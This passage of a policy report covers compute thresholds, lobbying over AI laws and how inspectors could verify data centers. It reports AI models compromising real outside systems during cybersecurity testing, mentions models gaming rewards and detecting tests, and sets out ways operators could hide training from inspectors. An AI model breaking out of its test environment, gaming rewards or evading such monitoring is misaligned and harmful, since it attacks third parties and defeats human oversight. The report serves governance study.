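|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Documentation and a data summary | Operations that update the weights |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | Everything that adds to capability, with exceptions |
| EU, changes by another company | A third of the original total | That company takes on a developer's duties | The compute used for the change |
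| SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports | Original run and later training by the developer |
| Scher draft, monitored | 10^22 | Prior approval by inspectors | Each training run |
| Scher draft, post-training | 10^23 | Ban | Each post-training run |
| Scher draft, main limit | 10^24 | Ban | Each training run |

The thresholds differ so much partly because they serve different purposes. California's threshold triggers paperwork that the companies crossing it can easily afford. The Scher draft would prohibit training above its main limit, which was deliberately set slightly below the frontier of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, had used about 3×10^24 FLOP.

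A numerical limit prevents disputes only if both sides measure it the same way. Scher and colleagues favor numerical limits because such limits avoid arguments about what vaguer words mean, and they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That treaty's history is less encouraging than they suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how to measure the size of an explosion from a distance, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check test sizes.

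### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, people outside the AI companies generally assumed that the best models had been trained with well over 10^26 FLOP. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) presented data on Anthropic's models going back to 2023. It showed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

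Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added the same day that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many models had used far less than 10^26. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, also reports Kaplan's forecast that, as research becomes more productive, a developer that put no limit on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

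backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public evidence, replied that the figure applies to "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He added that the damage to an agreement depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be a lot.

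Nesov had estimated that the first training run of the Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 operations, assuming 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate and guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit numbers and less data per parameter. A careful outsider had thus been wrong by a factor of three or more, partly from not knowing the number format, which any Anthropic engineer could have supplied.

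The disclosure weakens thresholds like California's, which are meant to single out the most capable models. It weakens inspection much less, because a run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 58 days on 50,000 chips with the speed and utilization of the worked example, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. It also has little effect on the Scher draft, because its main limit is a hundred times lower.

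Drafters should still ask Anthropic how it counted, because leaving out the discarded attempts in the worked example brought the total below 10^26. Anthropic also has a position to defend, having argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more of its own models as well as its rivals', so the disclosure does not look simply self-serving.

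### How a fixed threshold ages

Kaplan attributes the low figures to recent progress having come more from better algorithms than from larger training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had tried to measure this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. To see how much extra compute alone improves capability, they compared models within families that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data.

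On this scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points of capability, and better methods add 0.297 points a year. A year of better methods therefore adds as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.7×10^25 after one year, 2.8×10^24 after two and 4.6×10^23 after three. Models trained just below a fixed treaty threshold will therefore get steadily more capable.

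SB 53 became law in September 2025. At this rate, what took 10^26 FLOP then would take about 1.2×10^25 in December 2026, close to the figure Anthropic has asked for. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has been law since August 2024, and what took that much compute then would now take about 1.5×10^23, not far above the line for an ordinary general-purpose model.

These results depend on the sixfold rate, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. They had suitable data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the newest implies a much faster rate than the other two. Measuring only the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

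*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that "catch-up" progress cut the minimum training compute needed to match an existing model by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. A researcher at MIRI, the institute behind the Scher draft, wrote the paper.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute after two years for what now takes 10^26 |
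|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate, 2012–2023 | 25 months | 1.1×10^25 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 2.8×10^24 |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 13 months | 1.2×10^24 |
| 16× | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 3.9×10^23 |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 2.8×10^22 |

A reader objected to the sixtyfold figure because some of the earliest models in the comparison, such as xAI's Grok 3, had reached their level by using a huge amount of compute inefficiently, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of scientific progress. But treaty drafters need to know how much compute it would take to reproduce an existing capability, and the catch-up rate is closer to that. The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models, although distillation is one of the main ways to catch up.

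The rate may also depend on the size of the run. According to *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, two changes account for 91 percent of the efficiency gains at the largest scale: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs much more than small ones. If so, a limit of 10^22 would become outdated more slowly than one of 10^26, and a secretariat that cut all its limits by the same factor each year would tighten the low ones too fast.

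A compute limit can also be lowered only so far to keep pace with algorithmic progress before it becomes impractical to enforce. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the Scher draft's ban would have to come down from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about two years and seven months. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in about 18 days at 40 percent utilization. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of chips that a small business could own. This is the practical case for the draft's restrictions on algorithm research, its most intrusive part.

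Milder agreements will need a procedure for changing the threshold. The European Commission can already adjust the EU thresholds without a new law. An automatic annual cut would be quicker, but nobody should set one while the estimates range from one to fifty.

Developers could narrow that range a good deal. They routinely train the same recipe at several sizes, which produces the data that Ho and colleagues lacked for every company except Meta. Google DeepMind has already helped by funding the study and contributing two of its five authors. Developers would have some reason to skew the data they share, since a low rate would support leaving the threshold alone and a very high one would support abandoning compute thresholds.

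### Measuring something else

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they use training compute as a proxy because capability tests come after the training run, when someone could already steal the weights.

Tests can also be slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes one type in which novices simulate the steps toward a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, so that assessors can measure how much the model improved their chances. Such a test measures the danger much more directly than a FLOP count does, but it needs people, time and agreement on what counts as success. Evaluators are also struggling to keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, warn in their title that these capabilities "are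 getting harder to measure".

A cheaper option is a single index that combines many tests, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Kaplan prefers such an index to pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November as a basis for common limits. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. It is a single number, it is available before reinforcement learning begins, and it does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do.

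The main weakness of a limit on loss is that it misses everything the model learns after the loss is measured. In Kaplan's comparison, as reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

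Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse with small changes to the training method, with almost no harm to its business, because customers never see it. To score badly on a capability index, the developer would have to ship a worse product or lie. But a company might still hold back its best model. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, while the best model it had released scored 179.4, so a capability threshold has to apply to models in internal use too.

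Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining might even make models less safe, because developers would respond by building smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended. Anthropic's evidence for this argument is thin. Among four models from one generation, the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests, but the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The argument is still a good reason to avoid the option in the top row of the first table above, which counts only pretraining.

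Spending may help to exempt small companies, but it is a poor basis for a limit between states, even though companies already keep accounts. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. The pretraining run in the worked example takes 50.4 million chip-hours, which comes to $101 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so a slightly lower price would put it below the bill's $100 million threshold. Chips also perform more operations per dollar each year, so a fixed dollar limit permits larger and larger runs, in addition to the gains from better algorithms. A developer that owns its chips, or buys subsidized electricity from its government, can also choose among several defensible prices when calculating what a run cost.

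The remaining option is to count all the compute a company uses. Kaplan's findings support this, since compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research even if no single run is very large. It would also include the experiments and failed runs that the EU's count leaves out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular reports on how developers divide their compute among uses.

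Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, develop the idea into an accounting system. Each company would log the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose of every job on its chips. It would then publish the share of its compute that went to research on new capabilities. In their illustration, that share is 66 percent for a company at full speed and 20 percent for one that has agreed to slow down. The slowed company uses another 51 percent to serve customers.

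Chip-hours are much easier to check than FLOP. An inspector can compare them with the number of chips in the building, without knowing the token count, active parameters or utilization. But the company's own staff would label which jobs count as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

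## How the wording of thresholds and exemptions favors some firms

Two agreements could set the same limit of 10^25 FLOP and have opposite effects on competition, depending on their other clauses. For example, a revenue test can exempt small companies, while a clause on existing models can protect whichever company is ahead when the agreement is signed. Companies have lobbied over clauses like these in Europe, California and New York.

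### Three firms under three drafts

Consider three invented companies. Northgate, the incumbent, earns $50 billion a year and sells access to a closed model that it trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. Openfield earns $100 million and publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. Refit earns $800 million. It downloads Openfield's model, trains it further on medical data using 6×10^24 FLOP, and sells the result to hospitals without publishing the new weights.

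Suppose an agreement makes every covered company pay for outside testing and stronger security, and that this costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. Drafters are considering three versions:

- **Draft A** covers models above 10^26 FLOP if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million.
- **Draft B** covers models above 10^25 FLOP, counts all the training behind a product, and has no exemptions.
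- **Draft C** also starts at 10^25 FLOP but exempts open-weight models. It covers a company that modifies another developer's model only if the company adds more than a third of the original compute.

| Cost as a share of revenue | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Openfield | Exempt | 20% | Exempt |
| Refit | Exempt | 2.5% | Exempt |

Northgate should prefer Draft B, which treats all firms alike. Northgate pays the same amount under all three drafts, but its rivals pay only under Draft B, which costs Openfield a fifth of its revenue.

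Drafts A and C have the same effect today, but their effects would differ as the companies changed. Under Draft A, Openfield could train a model as large as Northgate's and stay exempt until its revenue passed $500 million. Under Draft C, Openfield would lose its exemption as soon as it stopped publishing weights. Draft C would also let the hospitals use a closed commercial product above the threshold that nobody had to test, since Openfield is exempt because its model is open and Refit is exempt because it changed the model too little.

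Real compliance costs are only partly fixed, since Northgate has more models to test, and more capable models take longer to assess. Penalties can also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be 3 percent of revenue for Northgate but about 15 percent or more for Openfield.

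### The threshold and the revenue test

A high threshold spares smaller developers. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission said that this would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and it named no European developer.

A compute threshold also favors companies with efficient training methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the company's December disclosure, while a less efficient company might need to exceed it to build an equally capable model. Anthropic has nevertheless asked for a lower threshold.

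Regulators can add other tests to catch what a compute threshold misses. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists factors the Commission may consider, including a model's parameters, its training data and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Northgate's customers all have accounts, but people who download Openfield's weights may never register, so this test would probably undercount Openfield's users.

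Revenue tests directly address the burden that fixed compliance costs place on small firms. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year, including their affiliates' revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A startup that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing could train a frontier model and avoid most of the law.

In a July 2025 transparency proposal, Anthropic had suggested closing this gap with cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research and capital spending. The spending test would have covered the startup. The revenue cutoff, a fifth of the one in SB 53, would also have imposed costs on smaller companies, so the proposal was stricter than the final law and would have been harder on Anthropic's smaller competitors.

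The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

A treaty should not copy either state's revenue test. Government laboratories have no revenue, so the test would exempt the developers that a rival state would worry about most.

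### Open weights and fine-tuning

The AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some duties, mainly writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so Openfield's 4×10^25 FLOP model would not qualify.

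To qualify, a model also needs an open license. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licenses that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama license has such a clause, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. One sentence in the guidelines therefore affects whether the best-known American open-weight models are eligible.

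There are good reasons to treat open-weight models differently. Outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission, and a company that cannot afford to train a large model can build on one. More than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in July 2026 that restricting open-weight models would leave AI capability in too few hands (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*). Nvidia sells chips used to run such models, so it would profit if they stayed unrestricted, but the warning could still be correct.

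Openness is a better reason to exempt developers from paperwork than from safety testing. Publishing a model makes some documentation redundant, but it makes testing before release more important, because the developer cannot recall the weights if it finds a problem. The EU's exemption roughly follows this distinction. In an international agreement, the exemption would also divide countries, since several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights.

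The next problem is who is responsible for a modified model. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have made the company that fine-tuned a model responsible only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, responsibility would have stayed with the original developer. This would have protected Refit and disadvantaged Openfield. Meta argued that the bill would create so much legal risk that developers could not release open models.

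### Military use and existing models

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a model that Northgate sold to both an army and the public would still be covered. If a treaty instead exempted any model "developed for military use", Northgate could seek a defense contract for its next training run and sell a civilian version later. Openfield would struggle to do the same, because an army is unlikely to want its model's weights published.

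Governments will want some military exemption whatever companies say, and they can reasonably argue that foreign inspectors should not see weapons programs. Drafters can limit the harm by exempting particular uses while still counting the training run.

Clauses on existing models can favor incumbents even more. The AI Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. That grace period is temporary, but a similar clause under a cap on training could keep competitors from catching up. Suppose a treaty bans new training runs above 10^25 FLOP but exempts existing models. Northgate could keep selling its 3×10^26 FLOP model, and no competitor could train one with as much compute.

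Better algorithms would eventually let a rival match Northgate's capability with a thirtieth of the compute. If the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the central estimate discussed above, this would take about 1.9 years (log 30 / log 6). A treaty that also restricted algorithm research, as the Scher draft does, would protect Northgate for longer.

Yet withdrawing existing models would disrupt every customer that relies on them, and published weights cannot be withdrawn. A fixed date for retiring the largest closed models would be a reasonable compromise. Drafters would also need to choose the cutoff date carefully, because if the treaty protects any model trained before it takes effect, every developer that can afford a large training run has a reason to start one while governments are still negotiating.

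### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper about a proposed change that could have labeled general-purpose systems high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed the paper and contrasted it with the company's public calls for stronger guardrails. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task.

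This wording would help Northgate and hurt Refit. Refit would have to meet the high-risk duties for the hospital software, even though it did only a small part of the training and knows much less about the model than Northgate. The companies' argument has some merit, because the same model can write poems or triage patients, and only a company like Refit knows which use it will have.

The text the European Parliament approved in 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties instead of calling general-purpose AI inherently high-risk, and OpenAI had encouraged this separate category, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reported that OpenAI told TIME it had written at policymakers' request and that the draft had since changed substantially.

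Digital Watch considers the lobbying a success, but the timing does not prove that OpenAI caused the change. Uuk argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that EU institutions were adapting the law to a major shift in the technology. The institutions also adopted binding rules for the most capable models, so OpenAI was still regulated even though it avoided the high-risk label.

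In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to prevent those binding rules by proposing that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American developers, had pressed for lighter rules. Mistral's Arthur Mensch argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

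The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act has binding duties and fines, but developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The open-weight exemption and the 10^25 threshold also suited Mistral, which published weights and trained smaller models than OpenAI. In this case the challengers and their governments lobbied for the weaker rule, so challengers as well as incumbents can shape these clauses.

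### Lobbying over American bills

California's SB 1047 divided the developers. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator for frontier models and to focus penalties on companies whose failures led to actual harm, instead of letting the state enforce detailed safety rules beforehand. Legislators removed the regulator and narrowed the state's power to enforce the rules before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety should be left to the federal government.

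The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Startups had wanted this limit, and it reduced opposition from small companies, but the governor vetoed the bill partly because it left out smaller models, which might also be dangerous.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with SB 53 if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have favored companies that had already signed one. The final law includes a much narrower version that lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

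Legislators also removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed. Anthropic endorsed the law anyway, and Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. He said transparency was the right approach while the risks were still unclear, and in June 2026 he called for the mandatory outside testing that these laws lack. Anthropic has therefore asked for weaker terms in one bill and for stricter terms than other laws contain. Even its June proposal covers only a small class of the most powerful models, as do OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans, according to Constantin.

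The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Washington in September 2025, has a different weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the bill defines deployment as giving somebody access to a model outside the developer's custody. The bill's ban on deploying an unevaluated system would therefore not cover a model that only employees used, though the developer would still have to hand over code, data and weights on request. The definition would favor Northgate, which can profit from an unreleased model by using it for research, over Openfield, whose business is to release models.

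### The dispute over internal testing

Exemptions for research and internal use became an urgent problem in July 2026, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three models had compromised systems at three outside organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One of the three models was a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

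The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Commission's AI Office has nevertheless asked both companies for information, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

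Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a model is in service because it has escaped. An unnamed Commission official answered that the EU would not enforce the law during testing, but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which reports both positions, says the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

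*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Those sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission says only that it is still assessing the companies' replies.

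Scannell's reading of the testing exemption is simpler, but it may not settle these cases. Before the attacks, Pistillo (2025) wrote in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a model can leave the exemption without a public release. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the EU, and the Act's recitals treat a model that its developer builds into such a system as being on the market. An internal model that employees already used for ordinary work in the EU might therefore be covered, while one they had only tested would not. Some of the tests may also have involved models already on sale, and the exemption applies only to testing before a model is placed on the market.

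Pistillo also examines an exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. He thinks it is narrow because the recitals distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research. A model that a company uses to design its next commercial model would probably not qualify.

American laws deal with internal use more openly, but they leave their own gaps. Kwon and Casper's comparison shows how differently the same unreleased model could fare:

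| Rule | Treatment of internal use | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably covered once in service in the EU | Where testing ends and use begins |
| SB 53 | Quarterly confidential risk summaries from large developers | "Extensive" internal use has no definition |
| RAISE Act | Similar summaries, plus registration | The same term, and the link to New York |
| Federal bill | Materials on request | How officials would learn that the model exists |

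Whether a firm must report an incident also depends on the rule's scope. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require one in future cases.

A broad research exemption benefits the largest developers most, because they have the most capable unreleased models and the most computing power to run them. But researchers outside these companies need some exemption too. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's exceptions often fail to fit how AI researchers work. Safety researchers, for instance, sometimes train a model to have a hidden flaw to check whether standard safety training removes it. A treaty without an exemption could forbid this work, and one that imposed heavy duties on every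 internal test would give developers a reason to test less.

Drafters could make the exemption depend on containment, which is close to the Commission official's position. Pistillo finds a model in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. An AI version could exempt experiments that stayed below a compute limit and ran on isolated machines. University laboratories would usually qualify, while Northgate's largest unreleased model would not. Anthropic's tests would have lost the exemption because of the internet connection, whatever the company had intended. The compute limit is harder to justify because, as Pistillo notes, some pure science is enormous, including the Large Hadron Collider.

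## What data-center layouts tell an inspector

Inspectors would visit data centers to check compliance with most of the rules described so far. They can find out how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and how much electricity they use. But these facts don't show whether the site is training a large model, serving customers or running experiments, because the same chips can do all three. Harack and colleagues warn that a site's size and hardware reveal only a limited amount about its computations. Inspectors therefore also need the operator's account of its work, and have to know enough about AI to notice when that account is false.

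### A walk through the building

The AI chips sit inside servers, metal boxes that often hold eight each. Their number and type put a ceiling on how much computing the site can do, so a small enough site could not train a large model alone. Some chips are built for inference, and a hall full of them suggests a site that serves users. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that engineers could probably adapt some of these chips for training without much effort. (Aaron Scher later led the work on the treaty draft discussed above.)

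Operators stack the servers in racks and join them with a fast network, often at more than 400 gigabits per second per chip. Large training runs need this speed because thousands of chips must keep combining their results. For inference, each copy of the model runs on a group of roughly ten to a few hundred chips, and the groups hardly communicate. A fast network across thousands of chips therefore suggests training, but the operator may have finished training and switched to serving customers. Experiments are even harder to recognize, because many small training runs side by side can look like one large run whose parts rarely exchange results.

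Slower links connect the cluster to the outside world. A steady stream of short requests and answers suggests that the site is serving outside users, although a company's own staff and AI agents produce similar traffic when they use its models. Heavy traffic between sites could come from training one model across them, as Google did with Gemini, or from copying data.

An inspector can learn little from a data center's storage. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is about 33 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A better sign of training is that the operator frequently saves new copies of the weights, because a finished model doesn't change. But the inspector would have to see what the operator was saving, and a site that serves many models also stores many sets of weights.

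Power and cooling show how heavily a site's chips are being used. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. Training usually keeps chips busier than inference does. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40 percent of a chip's peak speed and inference 20 percent. An operator could make training look like inference by running it at half speed. This would take twice as long or twice as many chips, which a government might accept. Liquid cooling can help distinguish an AI site from an ordinary data center, but it can't show whether the chips are doing training or inference.

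### Counting the chips

The simplest check is to compare the chips in the building with the operator's declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement first has to specify which chips it covers. This is difficult because, according to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks 460 of the declared positions at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one empty. If each check took two minutes, two inspectors could finish in a day, whereas a full count would take them about ten months. This works only if the inspector chooses the positions and the operator doesn't have time to fill the empty ones.

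Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to fake. H100s contain a secret digital key that could serve as one, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would withstand an attack by a capable state. Inspectors could add seals and cameras, and watch the entrances to make sure nobody moves chips between visits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is less proven but intrusive mainly during setup. Both methods show where the chips are, but inspectors need other checks to find out what the chips are doing.

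### Measuring and limiting traffic

Inspectors could attach network taps to the cables to record what the chips send each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines where the taps could go. Links between individual chips would reveal the most, but they are harder to tap because they carry around a terabyte per second, and some use proprietary technology or sit in the same package as the chip. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they reveal less of what the chips are doing.

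Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples of the traffic, which may also be encrypted. The last step would be to prove from these samples that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between the cluster and the outside world. This needs far fewer devices, but the design is still only an outline, and it doesn't settle how to judge whether the declared work follows the rules.

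A blunter approach is the slow cabling mentioned earlier, which would make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart would divide a site into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They calculate the limit from Llama 3.1:

1. During ordinary training, each pod works on different data and then shares its gradients, the corrections it has calculated for every weight. For 405 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 810 gigabytes.
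2. A pod finishes a batch of data every 6.2 seconds, so it has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.
3. A pod serving users handles about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits each, that is only 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.
4. Developers can train with much less communication. If pods shared gradients a hundred times less often and compressed them a hundredfold, they would need about 13 megabytes per second. The gap shrinks to about 150 times.
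5. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second, or one megabit, would make even this thrifty kind of training about a hundred times slower, while leaving enough for text inference.

Loading the model into a pod at this speed would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that briefly allowed full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these full-speed periods to share gradients, but each pod would have to process about 28,000 batches between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 batches between exchanges, on much smaller models.

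Inspectors could enforce the limit with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. They would also have to block hidden radio links, possibly by putting each pod in a metal cage, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

The biggest weakness is that the limit targets the sharing of gradients. As discussed earlier, reinforcement learning can use more compute to generate attempts than to update the weights. Pods under the limit could keep generating attempts or synthetic training data and refresh their weights whenever the switch opened. Developers know how much using weights that are two days old impairs training, and a drafter would need that information from them before relying on this check. The limit would also restrict some legitimate services, particularly those that generate images or video.

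### Comparing power with declared work

Power meters can show how long each server was active. From this, inspectors can work out the site's chip-hours and compare them with the operator's declared work, using the earlier hardware formula in reverse:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

The training run in the earlier example used 7.2×10^25 FLOP and took 50.4 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. If the inspector assumed 50 percent, the declared work would account for only 40 million of those chip-hours. The honest developer would appear to have hidden a fifth of its computing, enough for another 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

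Assuming too low a figure is the worse mistake. If the inspector assumed 40 percent but the developer had secretly reached 50, the developer could finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for a hidden run of 1.9×10^25 FLOP, and the inspector's accounts would show no discrepancy. Baker and colleagues would therefore assume a high figure and help honest operators reach it. They expect AI developers to have much of the relevant expertise, so the companies under inspection would know best what figure to assume.

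Even with precise electricity measurements, an inspector can't tell exactly how much computation a training run used, because the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the number format, clock speed, temperature and how much data it moves. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5×10^25.

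Inspectors could instead record a job's "signature", its pattern of power use and network traffic, while checking its code. They would then need to recheck the code only if the pattern changed or the operator introduced a new kind of job. Existing methods have successfully classified jobs from such patterns, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, to protect secrets.

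### Time and cost

Scher and Thiergart's estimates assume strong political support:

| Check | Time to readiness | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Under 1 year | Access to the site and inspectors' time |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Under 2 years | Permanent presence or equipment |
| Bandwidth limits | Under 2 years | New switches and restricted services |
| Power and traffic signatures | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
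| Rerunning samples of declared work | 1–5 years | A data center that both sides trust |
| Sealed monitoring devices beside chips | 2–5 years | Mass production and installation |

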